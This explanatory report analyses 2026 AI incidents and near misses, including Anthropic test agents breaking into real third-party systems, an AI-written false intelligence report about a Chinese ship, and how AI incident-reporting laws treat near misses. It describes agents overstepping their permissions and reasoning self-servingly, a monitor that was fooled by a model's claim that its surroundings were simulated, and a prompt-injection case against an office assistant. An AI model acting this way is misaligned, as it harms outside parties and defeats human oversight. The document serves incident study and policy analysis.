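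Anthropic probably has the data to count near misses, since it had to look for internet access to find the intrusions. In August it reported that models in its internal tests had exploited various faults in their sandboxes without compromising anything outside them. Those are near misses by most definitions, but the company again did not say how many there were.

The affected runs also included near misses. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and, according to a correction of 10 September, tried to enter several neighbouring systems but succeeded with only one. The owners of the others may never learn how close they came to a breach, like the helicopter pilots near Washington whose aircraft set off alarms in other cockpits.

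### The incident that the first search missed

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, before the April incidents that had been the earliest known. In the July search, Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, partly because it wanted to publish quickly, and the agent had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, whose researchers had also examined OpenAI's break-in. The recognition delay was between six and eight months.

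The January run also contained a warning. The model had accidentally cut off its target from the network, which made the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to abort, but another configuration error made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found the open connection, entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

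None of the AI agents in the OpenAI case alerted anybody, and this one did not report the intrusion either. But it tried to abort and could not, and that attempt is about the closest thing in these records to a report made at the time. A rule that notified staff whenever an agent tried to stop and could not would have flagged the run in January, before anyone suspected that a test could reach the internet. Some alerts would be trivial, but a stuck test is worth stopping anyway.

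After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

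That is reassuring about large intrusions, but less so than one might expect from the number of transcripts. Finding all four known incidents is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 40 to 100 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The wording also doesn't rule out milder cases, including the near misses.

The wider search also shows that the share of affected runs means little on its own. Seven runs out of 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, compared with one in 23,501 in July. The rate was about 2,900 times lower because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of records in which an intrusion was never likely, not because the models had become safer.

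### How the explanation changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct departs from what its developers intend. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely accepted this. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased toward whatever let them continue the task. It regretted relying on what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

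The new conclusion rests partly on resampling. Researchers go back to a chosen point in a transcript, change the evidence in front of the model and let it continue many times. Waymo's engineers did something similar when they replayed a takeover to see where the vehicle would have gone. For Opus 4.7, the results were:

| Evidence added to the transcript | Reruns in which the model acted against the real company |
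|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note to the model that access was prohibited | 0% |

The model had already written that the company was real, so further proof of this made no difference. It did act differently when it saw signs that it lacked permission. With the notice on the company's system, nearly all the remaining actions were limited to reading information. Anthropic could therefore have prevented this incident, or at least made it much less likely, by stating which systems the model was allowed to attack.

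Mythos 5 behaved differently. When it was easier to recognise that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic considers this incident the most worrying.

Resampling also changed the assessment of the research model. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from its newest model stopping once it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran the transcript from that point, the model backed off only about 5.5 percent of the time. The July judgement showed outcome bias because it treated one fortunate ending as typical. The run was a near miss for whichever system the model would have attacked next, since it was mostly luck that the model stopped.

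The researchers also questioned the models, as the hospital researchers in New York had phoned doctors about cancelled orders. The answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Opus 4.7 answered yes in 75 percent of cases when asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. A doctor may also be defensive, but she can remember the interruption that led to her mistake. A model questioned in a replayed transcript probably has no comparable memory.

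These experiments are all limited because Anthropic ran them on its own models and has not yet studied the January incident in the same depth. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

### Whether a monitor would have recognised the danger

Each affected run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert during the run would have left time to intervene. Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have raised an alert.

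The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three July incidents almost immediately, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic does not use these filters in hacking tests because they would block nearly every legitimate test for the same reason. They also would not help identify the runs that went wrong, since they would flag the legitimate ones too.

A different monitor checks internal transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated this as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. This monitor would therefore probably have missed the Mythos 5 run even if the run had been in the reviewed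 sample.

Monitors should still take written reasoning into account. In the research model's case, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. Its actions alone looked like an ordinary exercise. Reviewing each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, might catch both kinds of case, though with more false alarms.

Anthropic has since built live monitors that end a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It reports that they catch these incidents reliably. But its staff designed them after July with these cases in mind, so a new kind of incident would be a fairer test.

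### METR's review

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. METR's researchers had less access at OpenAI, which set the dates and supplied the records. The agreement's initial term was eight weeks, which the parties can extend. If the term began when Anthropic announced the agreement, it would have ended in early November.

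As of late November 2026, METR does not seem to have published its findings. It has published two other reviews of Anthropic that readers could mistake for those findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on a report Anthropic had written. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. The other review appeared on 5 November and concerns the use of AI in Anthropic's research. The Indian Express summarises it in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

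The terms for later work are better. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have had access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors since October. They may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Until METR publishes its findings, almost everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, the company responsible for them.

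### How other organisations learned of similar events

Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. Negative results like this are useful because they show what has been checked, but few organisations have published one.

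The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed its findings much faster than the companies did. It ran 122 tests from 25 to 28 July and reported publicly on 4 August that, in 10 of those tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute therefore disclosed each action within ten days of its occurrence.

The institute had advantages over Anthropic. It had given the model internet access on purpose, so it had a reason to check what the model did there, and it had 122 runs to examine instead of 141,006. OpenAI had also published its disclosure only days before the tests started. Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent, about 1,900 times Anthropic's share. The two shares measure different things, but the institute's is more relevant to a model that has both a hacking task and an open internet connection.

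The delays were longer at OpenAI and Google. On 18 June an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. In September, after press reports, Google confirmed an event that had happened during a test in May.

| Case | Event | Recognised | Disclosed |
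|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | To the organisations on 27 July, publicly on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Publicly on 9 September |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | By 4 August | Publicly on 4 August |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By August | To the government on 10 September |
| Google | May | By September | Publicly in September |

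The reporting delay in the Medicare case was at least ten days, and up to 40 days if OpenAI recognised the event at the start of August. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations in its first three incidents. It is unclear from the dates whether Google staff knew in May and did not disclose it or found out in September.

In another case, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it in early September. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, adds that outsiders had pieced the case together from about 18,000 public posts. OpenAI says there is no clear standard for reporting such events.

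The wiki is unusual because the agents left their traces in public, so outsiders could reconstruct what had happened without OpenAI's help, much as the Austin school district could use its own video of Waymo's vehicles. In Anthropic's four incidents, the decisive evidence was in transcripts that only the company and its partner could search. If Anthropic had not searched them, the two organisations it reached in July might still not know about the incidents.

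Anthropic's four incidents date from January onward, but they became known in the summer because somebody searched for them. Mines likewise report more near misses in the year after a death. The number of disclosures between July and September therefore does not prove that AI agents had suddenly become more dangerous. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI, cautioned when commenting on the Anthropic case that two laboratories' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern. Later cases have made a wider problem more likely, but estimating its size would require knowing how many tests each laboratory searched and how many of those had an open connection.

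## AI systems in use: errors caught by people before harm

Anthropic could search its transcripts for internet access because its test agents were not supposed to have any. A chatbot's wrong answer to an ordinary work question leaves no similar sign to search for, and often the only safeguard is a person who checks it. According to CNN, a late human check of a chatbot's answer stopped US forces from boarding a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026.

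### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives the steps as CNN's sources described them. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

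According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst's report on a Chinese ship's cargo looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They realised that the analyst had used AI for its contents and that it was wrong about the cargo, and they halted the operation.

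The harm narrowly avoided was an armed boarding on false grounds. A war would have required further steps, such as resistance by the crew or a military response from China, although one of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive made the more modest judgement that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

Officials must have recognised the error while the ship was still within reach, so the recognition delay was probably short. The public learned of it three to six months later, depending on when in the spring it happened, and only because people spoke anonymously to reporters. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone filed an internal report.

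### Named and unnamed sources

Many outlets covered the story, but they mostly retold CNN's account, so their number adds little evidence. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) gives the number of CNN's sources that supported each main claim. The table combines these numbers with details from other accounts.

| Claim | Who supports it |
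|---|---|
| The military prepared to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| Aircraft were already in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" | One unnamed source |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One unnamed source |
| The Pentagon is pushing for faster and wider use of AI | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a strategy published in January 2026 |

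Only the last claim comes from a named official, and it concerns policy, not the ship. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, an unnamed Defense Department official declined to comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", as a matter of policy. Because that policy covers all questions of this kind, the refusal is not evidence for or against the story.

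Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since written to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they asked for investigations by the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs. Their letter is on the record, but for the ship case it relies on "a public report" and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination (a false statement made up by a model). It therefore doesn't confirm CNN's account, even though senators in these positions may have access to classified information.

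A false report probably led to preparations for an interception, since four people agree that it did. It is less certain how close the military came to boarding, because fewer sources describe this and they may have heard it from the same colleague. Some of the sources also criticised the Pentagon's AI policy, which could have affected what they emphasised. The cause is even harder to establish from interviews, because even a well-placed official would need to see the analyst's conversation with the chatbot.

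### Records needed to reconstruct the case

An inspector general with full access could look for the following records.

| Record | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The analyst's prompt | It concerned intelligence on the ship's manifest. The wording is not public. |
| The model and its version | CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. |
| The sources the chatbot used | They included public information and signals intelligence. The documents are not public. |
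| The chatbot's answer | It misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. Neither the full answer nor the real cargo is public. |
| The edits | The analyst used AI again to prepare the report. The drafts are not public. |
| The check that stopped the operation | Officials looked at the report more closely. Who they were and what they compared it with are not public. |

The explanation for the error could depend on how the prompt was worded. Suppose the manifest listed high-pressure pumps. An analyst who asked what the pumps were for might get a list of industrial uses, while one who asked whether they could be part of a nuclear programme might get a yes, which could be true of many ordinary pumps. In the second case, the wording of the question would have contributed to the error.

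Published accounts differ on how the chatbot got its material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst gave it a mix of classified and public information, while Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot drew on government holdings. If the analyst supplied everything, an investigator could read the same documents and judge whether they supported the answer, but if the chatbot searched for itself, the investigator would also need a log of what it retrieved, including anything about a different ship.

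The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says the tool may or may not have been GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. But the developer of the commercial version probably could not see conversations on a classified network, so the government might be the only party with the log.

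With the prompt, the documents and the same version of the model, an investigator could rerun the question many times, as Anthropic did with its agents' transcripts. If 90 of 100 reruns produced the same mistake, the likely cause would be the prompt, the documents or a consistent weakness in the model. If only two did, the analyst was unlucky to get the mistake, and the lack of a second check would matter more. Reruns on a newer version might give the right answer every time, which wouldn't explain what happened in the spring.

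The drafts would show whether the second use of AI made the error worse. For example, the chatbot might first have written that the cargo "could include" nuclear components, and the formatting step might have turned this into a statement of fact. Commanders would then have received a firmer claim than the chatbot originally gave the analyst.

The analyst's beliefs are also uncertain. The Maritime Executive states that the analyst did not detect the error, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew of it before the report circulated. A log could show whether the analyst opened the original manifest after reading the answer, but only the analyst could explain why the answer seemed convincing.

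### Errors that look like normal operation

The public accounts give no sign that the chatbot malfunctioned in a way its operators could have detected. An authorised user asked a work question and received a fluent answer in the expected format. Software that monitors a service for crashes, slow responses or forbidden content would have had nothing to detect.

To flag the answer, a monitor would need an independent way to tell that the answer was wrong. One option is a second AI model that compares each answer with its source documents. This check might have caught the error if the manifest plainly listed something else. TechRadar's account suggests that officials found the mistake by examining the underlying information, so the military may have had enough information to disprove the claim from the start.

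The comparison fails when the documents are wrong. The senators' letter also mentions public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. An answer can match an old map exactly and still put a target in the wrong place. Only newer information, or a person who knows that the area has changed, can reveal the error. (These reports are unconfirmed too, and because a strike took place the case would not be a near miss.)

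Another difficulty is the number of answers. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar. Even 20 million prompts would be about 130,000 a day. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, and a checking model catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the sound answers:

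real errors flagged per day = 130 × 0.9 = 117

false alarms per day = 129,870 × 0.01 ≈ 1,299

positive predictive value = 117 / (117 + 1,299) ≈ 8 percent

Reviewers would get about 1,400 flagged answers a day, and more than nine in ten would be harmless. The error rates here are invented, but the problem arises whenever serious errors are rare.

Screening answers by how people use them would be easier. A rule could require a second analyst to check the original sources whenever AI contributed to a report that might lead to the use of force. The second analyst would have far fewer answers to check than the 130,000 a day, and software would not have to recognise the wrong ones. Analysts would have to declare their use of AI, or the system would have to record it. In the ship case, officials apparently learned that AI had produced the contents only when they looked more closely.

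The Defense Department official told The Daily Beast that the department is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". But CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for checking the output. Intelligence officials also told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI puts pressure on analysts to work faster, The Indian Express reports. Analysts in a hurry are less likely to open the original document, which is the main safeguard against this kind of error.

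When someone catches an AI system's wrong answer, the correction may leave no trace. An analyst who sees that a chatbot has misread a manifest can close the window and read the manifest themselves, and the log would contain the same question and answer as if they had believed the chatbot. By contrast, a doctor who cancels an order for the wrong patient creates a distinctive pattern in the hospital's log.

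### People and monitors in cloud services

Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, which give customers access to AI models over the internet. This is the best available figure on how often people notice problems that monitors miss, although it comes from a different setting.

That is a large share for a commercial service whose operator has good reason to monitor it closely. The monitors might still have caught some of these incidents if customers hadn't reported them first. An incident that a customer reports a minute before an alarm would have gone off is still recorded as detected by the customer.

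The figure also covers only detected incidents. Suppose a provider recorded 1,000 incidents, 383 reported by people and 617 by monitors, while another 500 went unnoticed. People would then have found 26 percent of the 1,500 incidents and monitors 41 percent. The study cannot show how many incidents went unnoticed.

For wrong answers, people probably account for much more than 38.3 percent of reports, because monitors find so few. That percentage comes from cloud incidents, which include outages and failed requests. Software can measure these directly, and customers notice them because their own work stops. A false statement about a ship's cargo interrupts nobody's work, so the share of wrong answers that nobody reports is probably higher as well.

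### How these events reach public collections

The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm as well as those that did, so the ship case would qualify. But it depends largely on published reports, and its monthly counts hardly matched the number of collisions that automated-vehicle companies reported in California. An internal error appears there only if someone notices it, someone tells a journalist, and an editor decides to publish it.

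The ship case became public because it involved China, nuclear weapons and a war, and because several people were willing to talk. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but the published accounts don't include enough detail to list them as separate events.

Errors in public material are much easier to collect. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes AI-generated images that Chinese operatives used to support false stories about the wildfires on Maui, in Hawaii. Researchers could find the images online. The entry is based on four published reports and lists the AI system's developer as "Unknown", so even a documented case may not show which model was involved.

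The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects events automatically from news sources, so volunteers don't have to submit them, but it misses events that never make the news. It also labels each event as an incident or a hazard. The OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026) concerns a video that President Trump shared of an attack that had not happened. The stated reason for the label is what such a video could plausibly cause during real tensions. However, the video had already done some harm to viewers who believed it.

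METR's narrower catalogue covers only incidents involving AI agents and had 44 entries in mid-2026. The number depends partly on what counts as one event. For example, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but a catalogue might reasonably list it once. The ship case may not belong in this catalogue, because the chatbot answered a question and people took all the actions that followed.

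Relying on news reports also makes near misses look rarer, relative to harmful errors, than they are. Suppose an organisation's AI tools make 200 serious errors in a year, and staff catch 150 of them before they cause harm. Journalists hear about ten of the 50 harmful errors but only one of the 150 near misses. A public collection built from their reports would contain 11 events, and only one of them (9 percent) would be a near miss, although staff caught 75 percent of the errors. Someone using the collection to judge how well people check AI output would conclude that they rarely catch mistakes.

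The dates can mislead too. A count by publication date would place the false report in September, although it circulated in the spring.

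## What AI laws and guidance require to be reported and logged

Few near misses reach the public collections of AI failures, and the main AI laws do little to change this. The EU, California and New York mostly require companies to report events that have caused serious harm. In October 2026 three US agencies published a definition of a near miss involving an AI agent, but reporting one is voluntary. EU law will also require companies to keep some systems' logs for at least six months, though Anthropic took longer than that to discover one of its four incidents.

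### A blocked command under the EU AI Act

Suppose a European electricity company uses an AI agent to plan maintenance. The agent may read data from the grid and propose work, but only staff may open a circuit breaker. At 14:10 on 2 March, while planning work on a power line that supplies 40,000 homes and a hospital, the agent sends a command to open the line's breaker. A permission check rejects the command, nobody loses power, and the agent moves on to another task. This is a near miss rather than an incident because the command had no effect.

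Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some AI used in running the electricity supply. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the event must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
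- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for any other reportable harm. The blocked command caused none of these harms, so the provider does not have to report it.

Even a real power cut might not be reportable. If the breaker had opened and staff had closed it an hour later, the disruption might have been serious but hardly irreversible, and the provider would have had to report it only if it had led to another listed harm, such as a patient's death.

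The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they limit the reporting delay but not the recognition delay. However, the European Commission's draft reporting form has separate entries for when the incident began and when somebody detected it, so a regulator could calculate the recognition delay.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which also applies only after such an incident has happened. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft code of practice that would have these developers describe the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable".

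### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The blocked command doesn't fit the three that require actual harm: someone dies or is injured after a person gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or the developer loses control of the model and someone dies or is injured.

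The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No injury or damage is required. If the agent had labelled its command a routine meter reading to get it past the permission check, that would be deception, but the check belongs to the electricity company, not the developer. SB 53 also limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. One breaker would probably not meet that threshold, so the developer would probably still not have to report the event.

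The law also excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI and Anthropic's hacking tests were designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not cover an agent that deceived its developer during one, though a company's lawyers could argue that it does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied reporting to harms such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, but the final version adopts California's definition. Both states would therefore treat the blocked command the same way.

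### The US agencies' "control incident"

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

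National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the two main definitions. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that maintain human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

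The agencies give unauthorised use of physical equipment as an example of a control incident, so opening the breaker would count. The command is probably a near miss, because the permission check blocked it. But the operator could argue that the check was so reliable that there was no foreseeable risk. That argument would be weaker if, say, other breakers on the same network had no check.

One event in the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July could count as both a near miss and a control incident. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, so this was a near miss for the software's users. It was probably also a control incident, because the agent had already contacted a real person without permission.

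The definition depends on the cause as well as the action. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. Suppose the maintenance agent had tried to open the breaker because a stranger had hidden an order to do so in an email it read. This technique is called prompt injection, and the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so the event would be neither a control incident nor a control near miss. The log would show the same command and rejection in either case, so staff may have to investigate before they can classify the event.

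TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. Ezell and colleagues describe a vulnerability that would be excluded. Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. The exclusion is defensible because existing cybersecurity rules already cover attackers, and an agent that follows an attacker's instructions needs different fixes from one that exceeds its task unprompted. But an organisation that counts only control near misses will underestimate how often its safeguards have to stop an agent.

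TechRadar also criticises the practices for being written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October. About half reached somebody outside the laboratory, and none of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA describing the main audience as developers of "cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". However, the practices ask those developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if that system was not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them.

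The agencies also ask organisations to voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency, after making any reports the law requires. The table shows how each set of rules applies to the blocked command and to two worse outcomes.

| Rules | Command blocked | Power off for an hour, nobody hurt | A patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report | Probably no report | Report within 10 days |
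| California's SB 53 | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report within 15 days if the developer had lost control of the model |
| OECD definitions | Hazard, no duty to report | Incident, no duty to report | Incident, no duty to report |
| US agencies' practices | Probably a control near miss, voluntary report | Control incident, voluntary report | Control incident, voluntary report |

The OECD counts any disruption of critical infrastructure as an incident, even a reversible one. An hour-long power cut could therefore appear in the OECD's statistics but not in the EU's.

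### How long logs last

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk. For most systems, the Act does not list the events to record, so it is unclear whether the agent's log would have to include a command that never took effect. The US practices are more specific and call for organisations to preserve rejected actions and tool calls as far as an investigation needs them. If the electricity company logged only commands that worked, its records for the afternoon of 2 March would show nothing unusual.

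Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The EU has postponed these duties, among others.

Suppose the electricity company keeps its logs for exactly six months and deletes the entry for 2 March on 2 September. On 10 October an engineer finds that another breaker has no permission check and wonders whether the agent has ever tried to open one. The engineer can no longer find out from the log. If the engineer had wondered this on 20 August, the company could have stopped the deletion and investigated.

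Some companies keep records of ordinary use for much less time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. The longer period helps only with events that a person or an automated system has already flagged. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers opt out of data storage, except where the law requires it.

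Several of the cases disclosed in 2026 took longer than 30 days to recognise. The last two columns of the table show whether a log would still have existed when the case was recognised if the company had kept logs for only 30 days or six months.

| Case | Event | Recognised | 30 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25–28 July | By 4 August | Yes | Yes |
| False tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | No | Yes |
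| Anthropic, earliest incident found in July | April | 24 July | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | No | No |

(TechRadar gives the delay for the false tip as 72 days, which leads to 28 September.)

Neither period applied to Anthropic's tests, and the company still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after six months, even a transcript from 31 January would have been gone by August. Anthropic might then never have learned that its model had tried eight times to abort the task.

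An outsider's records can sometimes replace a missing log, so TechRadar advises companies that might be affected by AI agents to keep their own audit logs, which the agents did not write and should not be able to alter. The advice is sound, although Mitiga may have a commercial interest in it. Such logs would not have helped with the blocked command, because no outsider received anything to log.

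### What an investigator needs

A log entry for 14:10 on 2 March would show that the agent tried to open a breaker, but not why. Ezell and colleagues divide possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the agent's task, its tools and the information it received. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person. The table applies their list of records to the blocked command.

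| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The developer's standing instructions and the user's request | Whether anyone had told the agent not to open breakers |
| Documents, emails and web pages the agent read | Whether a stranger had hidden an order in one of them |
| Written reasoning, responses and actions | Whether the agent had misread its task or knowingly exceeded it |
| Logs of the software around the model | Whether a filter had removed a warning before it reached the model |
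| Times and identifiers | Which run, user and version of the model were involved |
| Technical documents and a history of changes | Whether a recent update had introduced the problem |
| Settings, such as the random seed, and access to the same model | Whether the agent does the same thing again in a rerun |
| The tools' versions, permissions, state and errors | Why the agent was able to send the command at all |

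The settings matter because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems participants raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The US practices therefore call for organisations to preserve the model's weights and the environment it ran in. If the developer has since replaced the model, investigators can still read what happened in a complete log, but they cannot test what would have prevented it.

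Written reasoning is useful but may not match how the model chose its action. The US practices recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

Many of these records contain personal information. The maintenance agent might have read engineers' names and shifts, or a list of customers who depend on medical equipment at home. An agent with a browser could record somebody's purchases, location and private messages. Someone who stole the logs would get all of this, and the electricity company's logs would also show how its controls work.

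Companies can replace names with codes or combine records into totals to protect privacy, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers still recovered sensitive information. Removing more detail protects people better but leaves investigators with less evidence. For example, an investigator may need the exact email that misled the agent, and that email could also be the most private item in the file.

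Ezell and colleagues propose including only redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the full logs for investigators who ask for them. Developers would keep everything for an initial period and extend that period if there is an investigation. Ezell and colleagues also suggest a longer initial period for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. The longer initial period is the most useful of these suggestions for near misses, because it does not depend on anyone having noticed one.

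A company could also keep records of rejected actions for several years and delete the rest of the log sooner. Rejected actions are probably a small part of the log, so less personal information would be at risk. But the company would have to keep enough of the surrounding record to explain each rejection, and it would still delete the records of events in which only luck prevented harm.

### Mandatory or voluntary reports

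Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the law should require reports of near misses. Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue for mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents of any severity. A company that can choose what to report is likely to leave out what embarrasses it. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. OpenAI did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until reporters had found it. A regulator that received every company's reports could also notice when the same fault appeared at several companies.

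One objection is the number of reports. Suppose a country's AI agents carry out ten million tasks a day and a permission check rejects an action in one of every 1,000. That is 10,000 near misses a day. If an official spent ten minutes on each, the regulator would need about 208 people working eight hours a day to read them:

10,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 1,667 hours

1,667 / 8 ≈ 208 people

Most of these reports would concern agents that had tried to open a file they were not allowed to read.

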